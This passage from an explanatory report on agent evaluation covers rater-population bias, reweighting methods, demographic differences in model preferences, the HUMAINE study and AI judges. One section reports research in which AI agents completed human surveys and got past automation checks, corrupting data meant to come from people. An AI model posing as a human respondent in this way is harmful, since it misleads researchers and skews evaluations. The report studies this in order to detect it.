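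Companies that use agents may already pay for some of the human judging that evaluation requires. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's time on a typical GDPval task costs $361. GPT-5 produced a deliverable for less than a dollar, which is 474 times cheaper before counting any review. If an expert reviews each deliverable for $86 and redoes the 61% that don't beat the professional's work, the average cost is about $307, a saving of only 15%. These reviews are expert judgements of the agent on the company's own tasks, and recording the verdicts would add very little to the cost.

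## How the choice of raters biases the result

A company's own experts are convenient raters, but their ratings will mislead the company if its customers have different preferences. The size of this population bias depends on how much the raters' preferences differ from everyone else's.

### Calculating the bias

Divide the raters and the target population into the same groups, for instance by age. The bias is then

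bias = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × mᵢ

where pᵢ is group i's share of the rater pool, qᵢ is its share of the target population, and mᵢ is its mean judgement. Suppose people choose between sales reports by two agents, A and B:

| | Share of rater pool | Share of target population | Prefer agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 35 and over | 20% | 70% | 45% |

The pool prefers A 57% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45%), but the population would prefer it only 49.5% of the time (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45%). This bias of 7.5 percentage points changes the winner.

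The result is biased only if the age groups' shares of the pool differ from their shares of the population and the groups also differ in their preferences. The bias would be zero if 30% of the raters were under 35, as in the population, because both differences in shares would be zero, or if both age groups preferred A 60% of the time, because the two terms would cancel. The closer the contest, the less skew it takes to change the winner. This population is so evenly split that A would win in any pool with more than a third of its raters under 35.

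The formula assumes that the raters in each group judge like the rest of the group, which may be false. Suppose older people as a whole prefer A 45% of the time, but those who volunteer to test AI prefer it 55% of the time. The pool then prefers A 59% of the time, and the bias grows to 9.5 points.

### Where raters come from

Researchers usually find raters in one of four places:

| Raters | Why researchers use them | Who is mostly missing |
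|---|---|---|
| The researchers themselves, or students | They are quick to recruit and easy to train | People outside universities and AI companies |
| Crowdworkers | Hundreds are available within days | People who don't do paid tasks online |
| Arena volunteers | They cost nothing and bring their own questions | People with little interest in AI |
| Paid experts | They can check difficult work | The clients and beginners who will use the work |

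Some very small panels consist of students. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three Polish psychology students rated questionnaire items as unpaid interns. They knew the ratings were for a research paper but did not know its hypothesis, a precaution that is impossible when researchers do the rating themselves. After training, such a panel may apply a definition well, but three students of one subject in one country are a poor guide to other people's preferences.

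Crowdworkers are more varied, and researchers can recruit them to match a country's population on a few traits, but they may still be unusual in other ways. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) recruited 331 people from Prolific, in six groups by education and sex, to test a chatbot that advises German voters. Their median age was 30, and 88% had already used Germany's best-known voting advice website, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters. Balancing the sample by education and sex did not remove that difference.

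Quality checks can narrow the pool further. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people from Prolific's "AI taskers", who have experience in testing AI models. Participants also needed fluent English, a desktop or laptop computer, and a record of approved work. Each requirement probably makes the answers more reliable but the raters less representative of the public.

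Volunteers on an arena select themselves twice, first by choosing to use the site and then by choosing whether to vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out. On *Search Arena*, only about half of the conversations included a vote. The platform also required no login, and nobody can calculate the bias without knowing who voted. The voters also change over time, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), so a model's rating may move even if the model stays the same.

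The French government's arena has similar problems. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that promoting the site through schools and institutions reinforces this skew. These users' preferences may not match those of people with weaker digital skills.

On an arena, pᵢ should be a group's share of the votes, not of the voters. Suppose half the voters are under 35 and cast 20 votes each, while the older half cast five each. The younger half casts 80% of the votes. On *3D Arena* (2025), where people compare computer-generated 3D objects, the median voter cast eight votes, but 3.7% of voters cast more than 50 each. Those 3.7% must have cast at least 12% of all votes.

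### Whose judgement should count

The right target population depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. The owner of the bicycle shops needs the judgement of whoever will read the sales reports. A company choosing an agent to handle complaints needs its customers' judgement more than its managers'. A government that wants to know how well AI serves its citizens needs the judgement of the general public, including people who have never used a chatbot.

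Surveying only current users can be misleading. If an agent works badly for some people, they may stop using it, and the survey will then leave out those with the most reason to complain. A company that hopes to win these people back should include them.

Professionals are the right raters when the work is meant for other professionals, as a legal brief is. When the work is meant for clients, professionals can still check it for errors, but the clients should decide which of two correct reports is more useful.

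If a study surveys two groups of raters and both matter, researchers should report each group's answers separately. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, surveyed about 500 people on Prolific and 48 lawyers and judges. Averaging all the answers would have given the legal professionals about 9% of the weight, only because fewer of them took part.

The choice of target population can also bring a majority's preferences into conflict with a minority's. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models in late 2023 and score the answers. They then drew small groups at random from the US participants, found the model each group rated highest, and looked at how the other participants had rated it.

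Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by groups of 100 representative participants. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose models that suited the sample as a whole slightly better but its non-white members less well, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel.

US participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others. An evaluation that names a single winner will therefore pick a model that many people would not have chosen, no matter how well its raters represent the population.

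### When raters also choose the tasks

Arena volunteers bring their own tasks, so a skewed pool also produces a skewed set of tasks. In the example with agents A and B, the two age groups could have the same taste and still produce the same figures. Suppose everyone prefers A on 65% of coding tasks and 45% of other tasks. If three quarters of the under-35s' tasks involve coding and none of the older group's do, the younger group will prefer A 60% of the time (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 45%) and the older group 45%.

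The bias is still real if the evaluation is meant to cover everyone's tasks, but a developer could easily misunderstand it. Changing the style of agent B's reports to please young people would achieve little, because B's weakness is coding. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by having both groups judge the same tasks.

Kirk and colleagues found that different groups of people brought up different subjects. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Of the links they tested between personal traits and topics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Topics also affected how the models ranked. zephyr-7b did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could choose any subject,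 and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

Volunteers may also ask different questions than they would at work. According to *compar:IA*, arena users may write short, simple prompts to test the models instead of trying to complete a real task. An agent that is good at long, messy tasks would then have little chance to show it.

### Do different groups prefer different systems?

Kirk and colleagues tried to limit the effect of topics by including only participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. The model rankings still varied by participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US, llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa.

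Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy. The models are long out of date, and participants were judging chat replies of about 50 words. The sample was mostly white, Western and educated, despite the effort to recruit worldwide. The newer *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which describes HUMAINE, found larger differences by age than by ethnicity or politics.

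Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for cultural differences in ratings of whether text and images were safe or offensive. They searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of these, raters' cultural region helped predict their ratings even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. They estimate that ignoring culture would let about 10% of items pass as safe that people from some cultures consider unsafe.

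Other studies found little or no difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten raters chose how to act in each of many everyday situations, and their choices were consistent across demographic groups. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports no significant effect of location, language or experience on which AI answers people preferred. But that study had only 57 participants, too few to rule out large differences. It estimated that people whose first language was South Asian were 50% less likely to prefer the safer answers, though this effect was not significant.

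The measured differences between groups of raters also depend on how researchers analyse the data. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of online comments. Raters aged 60 to 64 gave scores about 0.3 points higher than the comparison group on a five-point scale, and scores also differed by race. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed these ratings and accounted for some individuals being harsher than others. No difference by age, gender or race alone remained, either in this dataset or in a second one on hate speech.

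The reanalysis is more convincing, because each person gave about 50 ratings and one harsh rater can make a whole age group look harsh. But Maurer and colleagues' method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it doesn't prove that the groups were identical. One link with age also remained. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', so the age groups differed mainly on comments that contained such words. An average over all comments would partly hide this difference.

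### Why small effects can still change the winner

The strongest evidence against worrying about raters' demographics comes from attempts to predict individual ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the US had judged things like the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rating. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and the rater's ID number.

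For raters whose other judgements were in the training data, a rater's ID number improved the model's predictions much more than demographic traits did. The small benefit from the traits came mainly from raters with a unique combination of them, which the model could use to identify the person. For new raters, the traits barely helped. The model had apparently learned how particular people rate, but almost nothing about how their demographic groups rate.

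*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that raters' recorded traits explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in ten datasets of subjective ratings, but more than 70% in an election survey. Differences between individual raters can have a much larger effect. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose between two stories at a time, and in 12 of 18 comparisons, the votes depended more on who was reading than on which pair they read.

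Some of the variation is impossible to predict from any trait. In *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) point out that the same person may answer the same question differently on another day.

It is tempting to conclude that the make-up of the rater pool hardly matters, but this doesn't follow. In the example with agents A and B, the two age groups differ by 15 points. The share of the variation in individual votes that age explains is

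q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₂)² / (m(1 − m))

where q is the younger group's share of the population, m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' preferences for A, and m is the population's. This comes to 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.15² / (0.495 × 0.505), or 1.9%. Knowing a voter's age would be nearly useless for guessing their vote, and yet the skewed pool picked the wrong winner.

Individual quirks mostly average out over many raters, but differences between groups do not. So although the evidence from Orlikowski and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that a 60-year-old rater speaks for other 60-year-olds, it does little to justify ignoring that an arena has hardly any raters over 60, especially if the top agents have similar scores.

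Most of these studies, like those on why raters disagree, concern short texts, often offensive ones, so their results may not carry over to agents' work. When raters judge that work, their experience of the job could matter more than their age or culture, but the only rater details that all the datasets combined by Orlikowski and colleagues include are age, gender, race and education.

### An agent that works better for some users

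An agent can also perform differently for different people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria use a customer-service agent running on GPT-4o. The participants received online-shopping tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with different switches. A program checked whether the shop's database ended up in the correct state and whether the agent had supplied the required information, so the results measure the agent's success, not the users' opinions.

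Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, and each participant attempted four. In the US, they recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), based on how participants described themselves. Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 and over had only 22.

τ-Bench normally uses a language model to play the customer, so Seshadri and colleagues also compared the agent's success with real people and with a simulated user. Their measure, the calibration error, is

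error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts. Zero would mean that the simulated user predicted the agent's success perfectly at every level.

| Users | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
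| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two US groups remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%. The agent took the right kind of action but got details wrong, such as the item to exchange, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English. The differences between countries were not significant.

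It is uncertain how much of the gap is due to dialect. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so the two groups may have differed in other ways the study did not measure. The study also tested only one agent, built on a model from 2024, and current agents may do better with both groups.

The simulated user was a worse substitute for some groups than for others, but the calibration errors are less certain than the success rates. If forty people attempt four tasks each, there are only about 27 attempts per difficulty level, so chance alone would typically move a success rate by nine or ten points. The gap between 13.0 and 18.9 is therefore weak evidence about young AAVE or Indian users. The gap between 11.7 and 20.3 is more convincing because it is based on more people.

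The simulated user was also more polite than real people, using words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of its turns, compared with 19.9% for people. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, its predictions improved for AAVE speakers and for people in India and Kenya, but got worse for speakers of Standard American English and people in Nigeria.

The same agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

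The bias formula also applies to success rates. Suppose a shop tests this agent only with speakers of Standard American English, but 20% of its customers speak AAVE. The measured success rate would be 50.6%, while the true rate would be 48.4%. The bias is only 2.2 points, but the customers who speak AAVE would get much worse service. A company therefore needs to see the results for each group as well as a correct average.

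### When AI answers in place of a rater

Some judgements collected from human raters may come from AI. Some raters ask a chatbot for help, and a dishonest one could have an agent do the whole task. In the bias formula, such answers are an extra group whose share of the target population is zero. Suppose the human raters are perfectly representative and prefer agent A 49.5% of the time, but AI-written answers prefer it 80% of the time. If AI writes 1% of the answers, A gains 0.3 percentage points. If it writes 15%, A gains 4.6 points and wins with 54.1%.

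AI answers could also add to an existing bias. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings by 23 language models with those of different groups of people. When the models were not told to imitate anyone, their ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated raters, who are already common in many rater pools.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how common AI help is. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 pieces of their work. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of these, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The 5% of workers who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted work.

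The low total is reassuring, but more than half of the assisted work included AI content for a personal or subjective answer, such as a preference or an evaluation. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted work, including all 60 cases in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Workers used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid tasks, and judging an agent's work usually takes longer and pays better. The true rate of AI use may be higher than measured, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, and Sehgal and colleagues did not have those records.

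The choice of platform makes a large difference to how many people seem to answer with AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that under 10% of people surveyed on Prolific appeared to have used AI for their written answers, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each figure comes from about 50 people in mid-2025, and Xu and Malkin inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text.

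Studies disagree about how many respondents are entirely automated. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automation in 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk, but in 1% or fewer elsewhere. The detected answers looked more like those of older, simpler bots than those of AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

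The studies used different tests, and a careless person might fail some of them, so the higher figures don't show that 41% of participants were machines. The lower figures come from a less independent source. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the lead researcher works for Prolific and the study used Prolific's own detector. In a trial, however, that detector correctly classified all 125 AI surveys and all 124 human ones.

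Agents can complete such surveys. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agent set-ups 40 times each on a survey that 3,242 people had answered through Prolific, and compared the results with the human answers. Every set-up failed at least one of the checks for automation, but no single check reliably caught them all. Some set-ups cost nothing to run beyond electricity, so low pay for surveys may not deter people from using agents.

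The agents' written answers differed from people's much more clearly than their numerical ratings or response times did. Evaluators who collect only votes or scores therefore lose the most useful evidence of whether a person or an AI did the judging. Asking raters to explain some of their verdicts in their own words would help. Comparing each rater's answers across many tasks would also help, because a few people seem to do most of the AI-assisted work.

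## Recruiting by group and weighting the votes

An evaluator can correct for an unrepresentative rater pool before or after collecting the judgements. Before collection, they can recruit a fixed number of people from each group, which is called stratified recruitment. Afterwards, they can reweight the judgements so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population, which is called post-stratification. Post-stratification works only if the evaluator knows which groups each rater belongs to and how large those groups are in the population.

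### The price of the correction

In the example with agents A and B, 80% of the raters were under 35, compared with 30% of the population. A rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. With 1,000 raters, the weights are:

| | Raters | Weight | Prefer agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 800 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 60% |
| 35 and over | 200 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 45% |

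The 800 younger raters now count as 300 people and the 200 older raters as 700. Agent A's share of the vote falls from 57% to 49.5%, which matches its share in the population.

The corrected result is less precise, because it depends mainly on 200 people. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted raters would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of rater i. Here it is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390. The 95% margin of error grows from ±3.1 percentage points to ±5.0, so the evaluator can't tell which agent the population prefers. The unweighted votes would have told them, with apparent confidence, that it was A.

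The evaluator could match the precision of 1,000 representative raters by recruiting about 2,560 people from the same skewed source, or by recruiting 300 younger and 700 older people from the start. If a younger rater costs $5, the second option is cheaper unless an older rater costs more than about $47. Discarding the surplus younger raters would be worse than weighting them, because only 86 younger raters could be kept alongside the 200 older ones.

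Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If the two age groups differed by only two points in their preference for A, the skewed pool would bias the estimate by one point. Weighting would remove that bias but raise the typical total error from about 1.9 points to 2.5. With this pool, weighting helps only if the groups differ by more than about four points.

### Partial pooling

The problem gets worse with more traits, because each combination of traits contains fewer people. Two sexes and seven age bands make 14 combinations, or cells, so a sample of 100 has about seven people in each. The evaluator could use each cell's average, which is very noisy, or the overall average, which hides any real differences between cells.

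Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

(n × group average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

where n is the number of raters in the group. The constant k is σ²/τ², where σ is the spread of individual votes within a group and τ is the typical distance of a group's true average from the overall one. For votes near 50%, σ is 50 points. If τ is 5 points, k is 100. Suppose 26 raters in one group prefer agent A 65% of the time and the overall figure is 50%. The estimate for that group is 53%. With 2,000 raters it would be 64%, because there is much less reason to doubt the group's own average.

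Political scientists combine partial pooling with weighting to estimate opinion in small areas. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes the method, multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), as their standard approach. A statistical model estimates the average opinion y in each cell c, and the final result is

Σ π_c × y_c

where π_c is the cell's share of the population. This requires the size of every cell, such as the number of women over 70 with a degree, and not just the separate totals for women, people over 70 and graduates. When only the totals are available, an evaluator can use raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample matches all the totals.

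Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, repeatedly drew small samples from a Korean survey of 8,675 people and used them to estimate how many people in each of 14 cells used services such as YouTube and messaging apps. Partial pooling with 100 respondents was about as accurate as simple cell averages with 400. Raking sometimes failed at the smallest sample sizes because no set of weights could match all the totals.

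A fourfold saving would matter a great deal to anyone paying experts to judge agents, but it may not carry over to agent evaluation. Media use varies strongly with age, which gives the model a clear pattern to learn, but preferences between two agents may not vary as strongly. The method's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow, and this got worse as the samples grew.

### HUMAINE's participants and questions

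HUMAINE applies all of these methods to language models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of the recruitment platform Prolific describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. In the study, 23,404 participants in the US and the UK compared 28 models.

Petrova and colleagues recruited from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Each group had its own tournament, and *HUMAINE* (2025), an article the team posted on Hugging Face, gives a target of about 1,000 participants per group. Because the groups overlap, a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part three times, once for each group. The total number of participants may therefore count some people more than once.

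Participants chose their own topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they answered five questions, each with the option of a tie. In the first four, they chose which model was better at the task and its reasoning, at communication, at adapting to the conversation, and on trust, ethics and safety. In the fifth, they chose an overall winner. A language model checked for careless answers, and fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed after receiving three warnings.

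### HUMAINE's statistical model

The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties. HUMAINE's version also lets a model's strength depend on who is judging. For models i and j, it first calculates i's advantage with a particular rater:

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ) / √3

It then turns this advantage into three probabilities:

P(i wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

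- θᵢ is model i's baseline skill on the question being asked.
- Δuᵢ is the sum of three adjustments to that skill, for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. A positive adjustment means that the group likes the model more than other groups do.
- Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.
- ν is the tendency to declare a tie. Between evenly matched models, the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), so ν = 0.22 gives 10% and ν = 3.7 gives 65%.
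- Z is e^η + e^(−η) + ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose model A's baseline skill is 0.2 higher than model B's, and ν is 0.22. With no adjustments, A wins 54% of comparisons, loses 36% and ties the rest. Now suppose A's adjustment is +0.15 for the youngest age group, 0 for the middle one and −0.15 for the oldest, while B appeals equally to everyone. A then wins 58% of comparisons among the youngest raters and 50% among the oldest.

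Partial pooling enters through the size of the adjustments. All the age adjustments for a given question share a scale, τ:

u = (u_raw − average u_raw) × τ

Here u_raw is a model's unscaled adjustment for one age group, and the average is over all age groups. If the age groups disagree consistently, the estimate of τ rises and the adjustments grow. Otherwise, τ and all the age adjustments shrink towards zero. Ethnicity and politics each have their own τ. The prior for τ favours small values, with a mean of 1/12, so it takes a fair amount of evidence to produce a large difference between groups.

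The last step weights the adjustments by each group's share of the population:

θᵢ(population) = θᵢ + (Σ w_age u_age + Σ w_eth u_eth + Σ w_pol u_pol) / √3

If the three age groups in the example make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, A's weighted age adjustment is −0.015, which lowers its skill by about 0.009. Unlike standard MRP, this calculation needs only the population shares for each trait separately, because the model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes all the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from a less certain source.

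A model's published score is its expected total number of points from one comparison with each of the other 27 models, counting a tie as half a point.

### Differences by age, ethnicity and politics

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. All of them are now old, so the differences between groups of people are more interesting than the ranking.

| Trait | Average distance between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank |
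|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The effect of age is clearest for Magistral Medium, a model by the French company Mistral. In the US it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of this movement is due to chance. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move one of them several places. But the 22 groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected all three traits about equally. If chance explains no more than the 1.3 places seen for ethnicity, much of the shift by age is probably real.

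How much the differences between groups matter depends on the decision. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* concludes that a single overall leaderboard is insufficient, but the same team wrote in an earlier article that the differences were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". Both conclusions are defensible, because a company that wants one good model for everybody could have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking at the group results, while one with mostly young customers might have chosen Magistral Medium.

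Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing the overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may have given them no chance to behave unsafely. The second explanation seems more likely for conversations about recipes or football. An evaluator who wants the public's view of safety should therefore choose tasks in which an agent could do something unsafe, such as sharing a customer's address.

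Older participants were slightly less decisive, with overall ties rising from 9.7% among the youngest group to 12.5% among the oldest.

### What the weights can't repair

Prolific has a commercial interest in these results, because a finding that demographics matter helps it sell access to selected participants. It advertises *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*, a service that lets customers select from over 300,000 participants by more than 300 attributes. However, the data are public, and other researchers have already reanalysed them.

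A more serious problem is that every participant came from Prolific. Weighting corrects the older participants' share of the vote, but it can't make them resemble older people who don't do paid tasks online. In the earlier example, where older volunteers preferred agent A 55% of the time and older people in general 45%, weighting lowers A's share from 59% to 56.5%, but the true figure is 49.5%. If the older volunteers liked A more than the younger raters did, weighting would increase the bias.

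An evaluator also cannot weight votes by a trait that nobody recorded. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that HUMAINE's model leaves out gender, education and income. It also leaves out raters' jobs. Some statistical methods give the right answer if either the model of people's opinions or the model of who joins the sample is correct. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), nobody has shown that MRP has this property.

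HUMAINE's model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Petrova and colleagues tested this using tie rates and found that combinations of two traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between cells. The largest deviation was 8.5 percentage points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity in the UK. But some of those cells were tiny. The smallest, Black supporters of Reform UK, had 26 observations, and a tie rate based on so few is typically off by about six points. The test also measures only whether some groups declare more ties, not whether they prefer different models.

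The participants judged short chats, with a median of six turns. They were looking for information in 71.5% of the conversations and wanted technical help in only 2.4%, so the study provides little evidence about whether older and younger people would disagree about a finished sales analysis or a repaired spreadsheet.

### One score or several

Even a perfectly weighted average hides how people disagree. The population's 49.5% preference for agent A combines 60% among younger people with 45% among older people, but 95% and 30% would give the same average. In the first case either agent would be reasonable for everyone, but in the second a company should probably offer both.

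In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such splits in votes from LMArena, grouped by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two randomly drawn language groups would prefer opposite models. For the five most divisive pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. These extreme cases include well-known models. Voters writing in languages other than English liked Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although Opus was stronger overall.

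Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing a ranking with a "robust lottery", a set of probabilities for choosing among several models. They set the probabilities to make results as good as possible for the worst-served group. With the pooled LMArena votes, all the probability went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the robust lottery divided it among four models. When they applied the method to HUMAINE's votes, grouped by ethnicity, it again improved results for the worst-served groups and made them modestly worse for the best-served. The lottery suits a service that can offer several models, but a shop owner who needs one agent would learn more from a table of results by group.

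Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They examined about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages and found that roughly two thirds of the decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that each was offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. They see this as a sign of groups with conflicting tastes. But two thirds of the votes would also cancel out if every voter had the same taste and one model won 67% of the time.

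Their better evidence is that rankings within a single language were far more clear-cut than rankings from random groups of votes. Language probably matters, but the size of the effect is doubtful, because they ranked up to 52 models from groups with as few as 50 votes, where a model can easily go unbeaten and get an extreme rating. The data also don't identify the voters, so nobody could reweight these votes by age or check how many came from the same person.

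When results are reported for 22 groups, about one group will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level by chance alone, which is another reason to use partial pooling. Each group also needs 384 votes to measure one pair of agents to within ±5 points. Since each person belongs to an age group, an ethnic group and a political group, HUMAINE's 22 groups would need at least 3,456 people. That would cost about £7,800 at HUMAINE's £2.25 per session, or over $160,000 at GDPval's $47 for an hour-long comparison.

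### Beyond the US and UK, and beyond chat

Representative sampling has spread to other countries, but so far mainly for chat. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, used the polling company YouGov to recruit 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in their own language and chose one of four replies to each. Three of the replies were written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular ones.

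People within each country disagreed widely, but the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested were much more alike, and their English answers matched only 41% of participants' preferences. Representative recruitment is limited here because if every model gives a secular answer, religious raters can't show that they would have preferred something else, however many take part.

*PLURAL* (2026) covers 20 countries, with 100 people from each, chosen to match the population by sex, age and education. However, a language model used their answers to an existing survey to generate their preferences between replies, so nobody in the sample judged any output.

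For agents, no published study seems to have asked a representative sample of the public to judge finished work. The closest attempts lack either the sample or the judging:

| Study | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on AI agents | 503 people, representative of the US and India | Discussed how agents should behave |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 US adults who had used AI | Said which tasks they would delegate |
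| *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* | 31 people, 23 of them men | Tried two commercial agents |
| Seshadri and colleagues | About 40 people in most groups, in four countries | Used a customer-service agent |

In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants wanted to approve an agent's final decision on risky tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found a similar wish for human control in people's responses to 45 hypothetical scenarios. Such answers can help an evaluator decide what raters should look for, but they don't show which agent does better work. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) used real agents, but most already used AI chatbots frequently.

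Seshadri and colleagues came closest, but a program scored the results. Their study also shows why stratified recruitment may still require weighting. Nearly half of their US participants spoke African American Vernacular English, so their overall US success rate of 45.2% underestimates the rate for a shop like the one in the earlier example, where 20% of customers speak it and the expected rate was 48.4%.

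A census is often the wrong source of weights for evaluating agents' work. A company testing a customer-service agent can take each group's share from its customer records. A platform like DSArena could ask users about their jobs and experience with data, then let each reader weight the votes to match their own staff. GDPval gives each of its 44 occupations five tasks, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. Weighting the results by the number of people in each occupation would give a better estimate of how agents perform across the workforce those occupations cover, but it would reduce the effective sample size.

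## Using AI judges to reduce human work

Few evaluators can afford a representative panel of experts every time an agent changes. An AI judge is a language model or agent that rates work in place of a person, and it costs far less. It can replace human raters entirely or rate everything while people check a sample.

### How an AI judge works

In the simplest set-up, a program sends a language model the task, the output and instructions for rating it. The model replies with a verdict and usually a reason. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether chatbots leave people in control of their own decisions and learning. In one test, a statistics student wants help with a problem but not the answer. The judge, OpenAI's o3, starts from 10 points and makes fixed deductions, such as 7 for giving away the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.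 One older model's reply drew 18 points of deductions and received the minimum score of zero.

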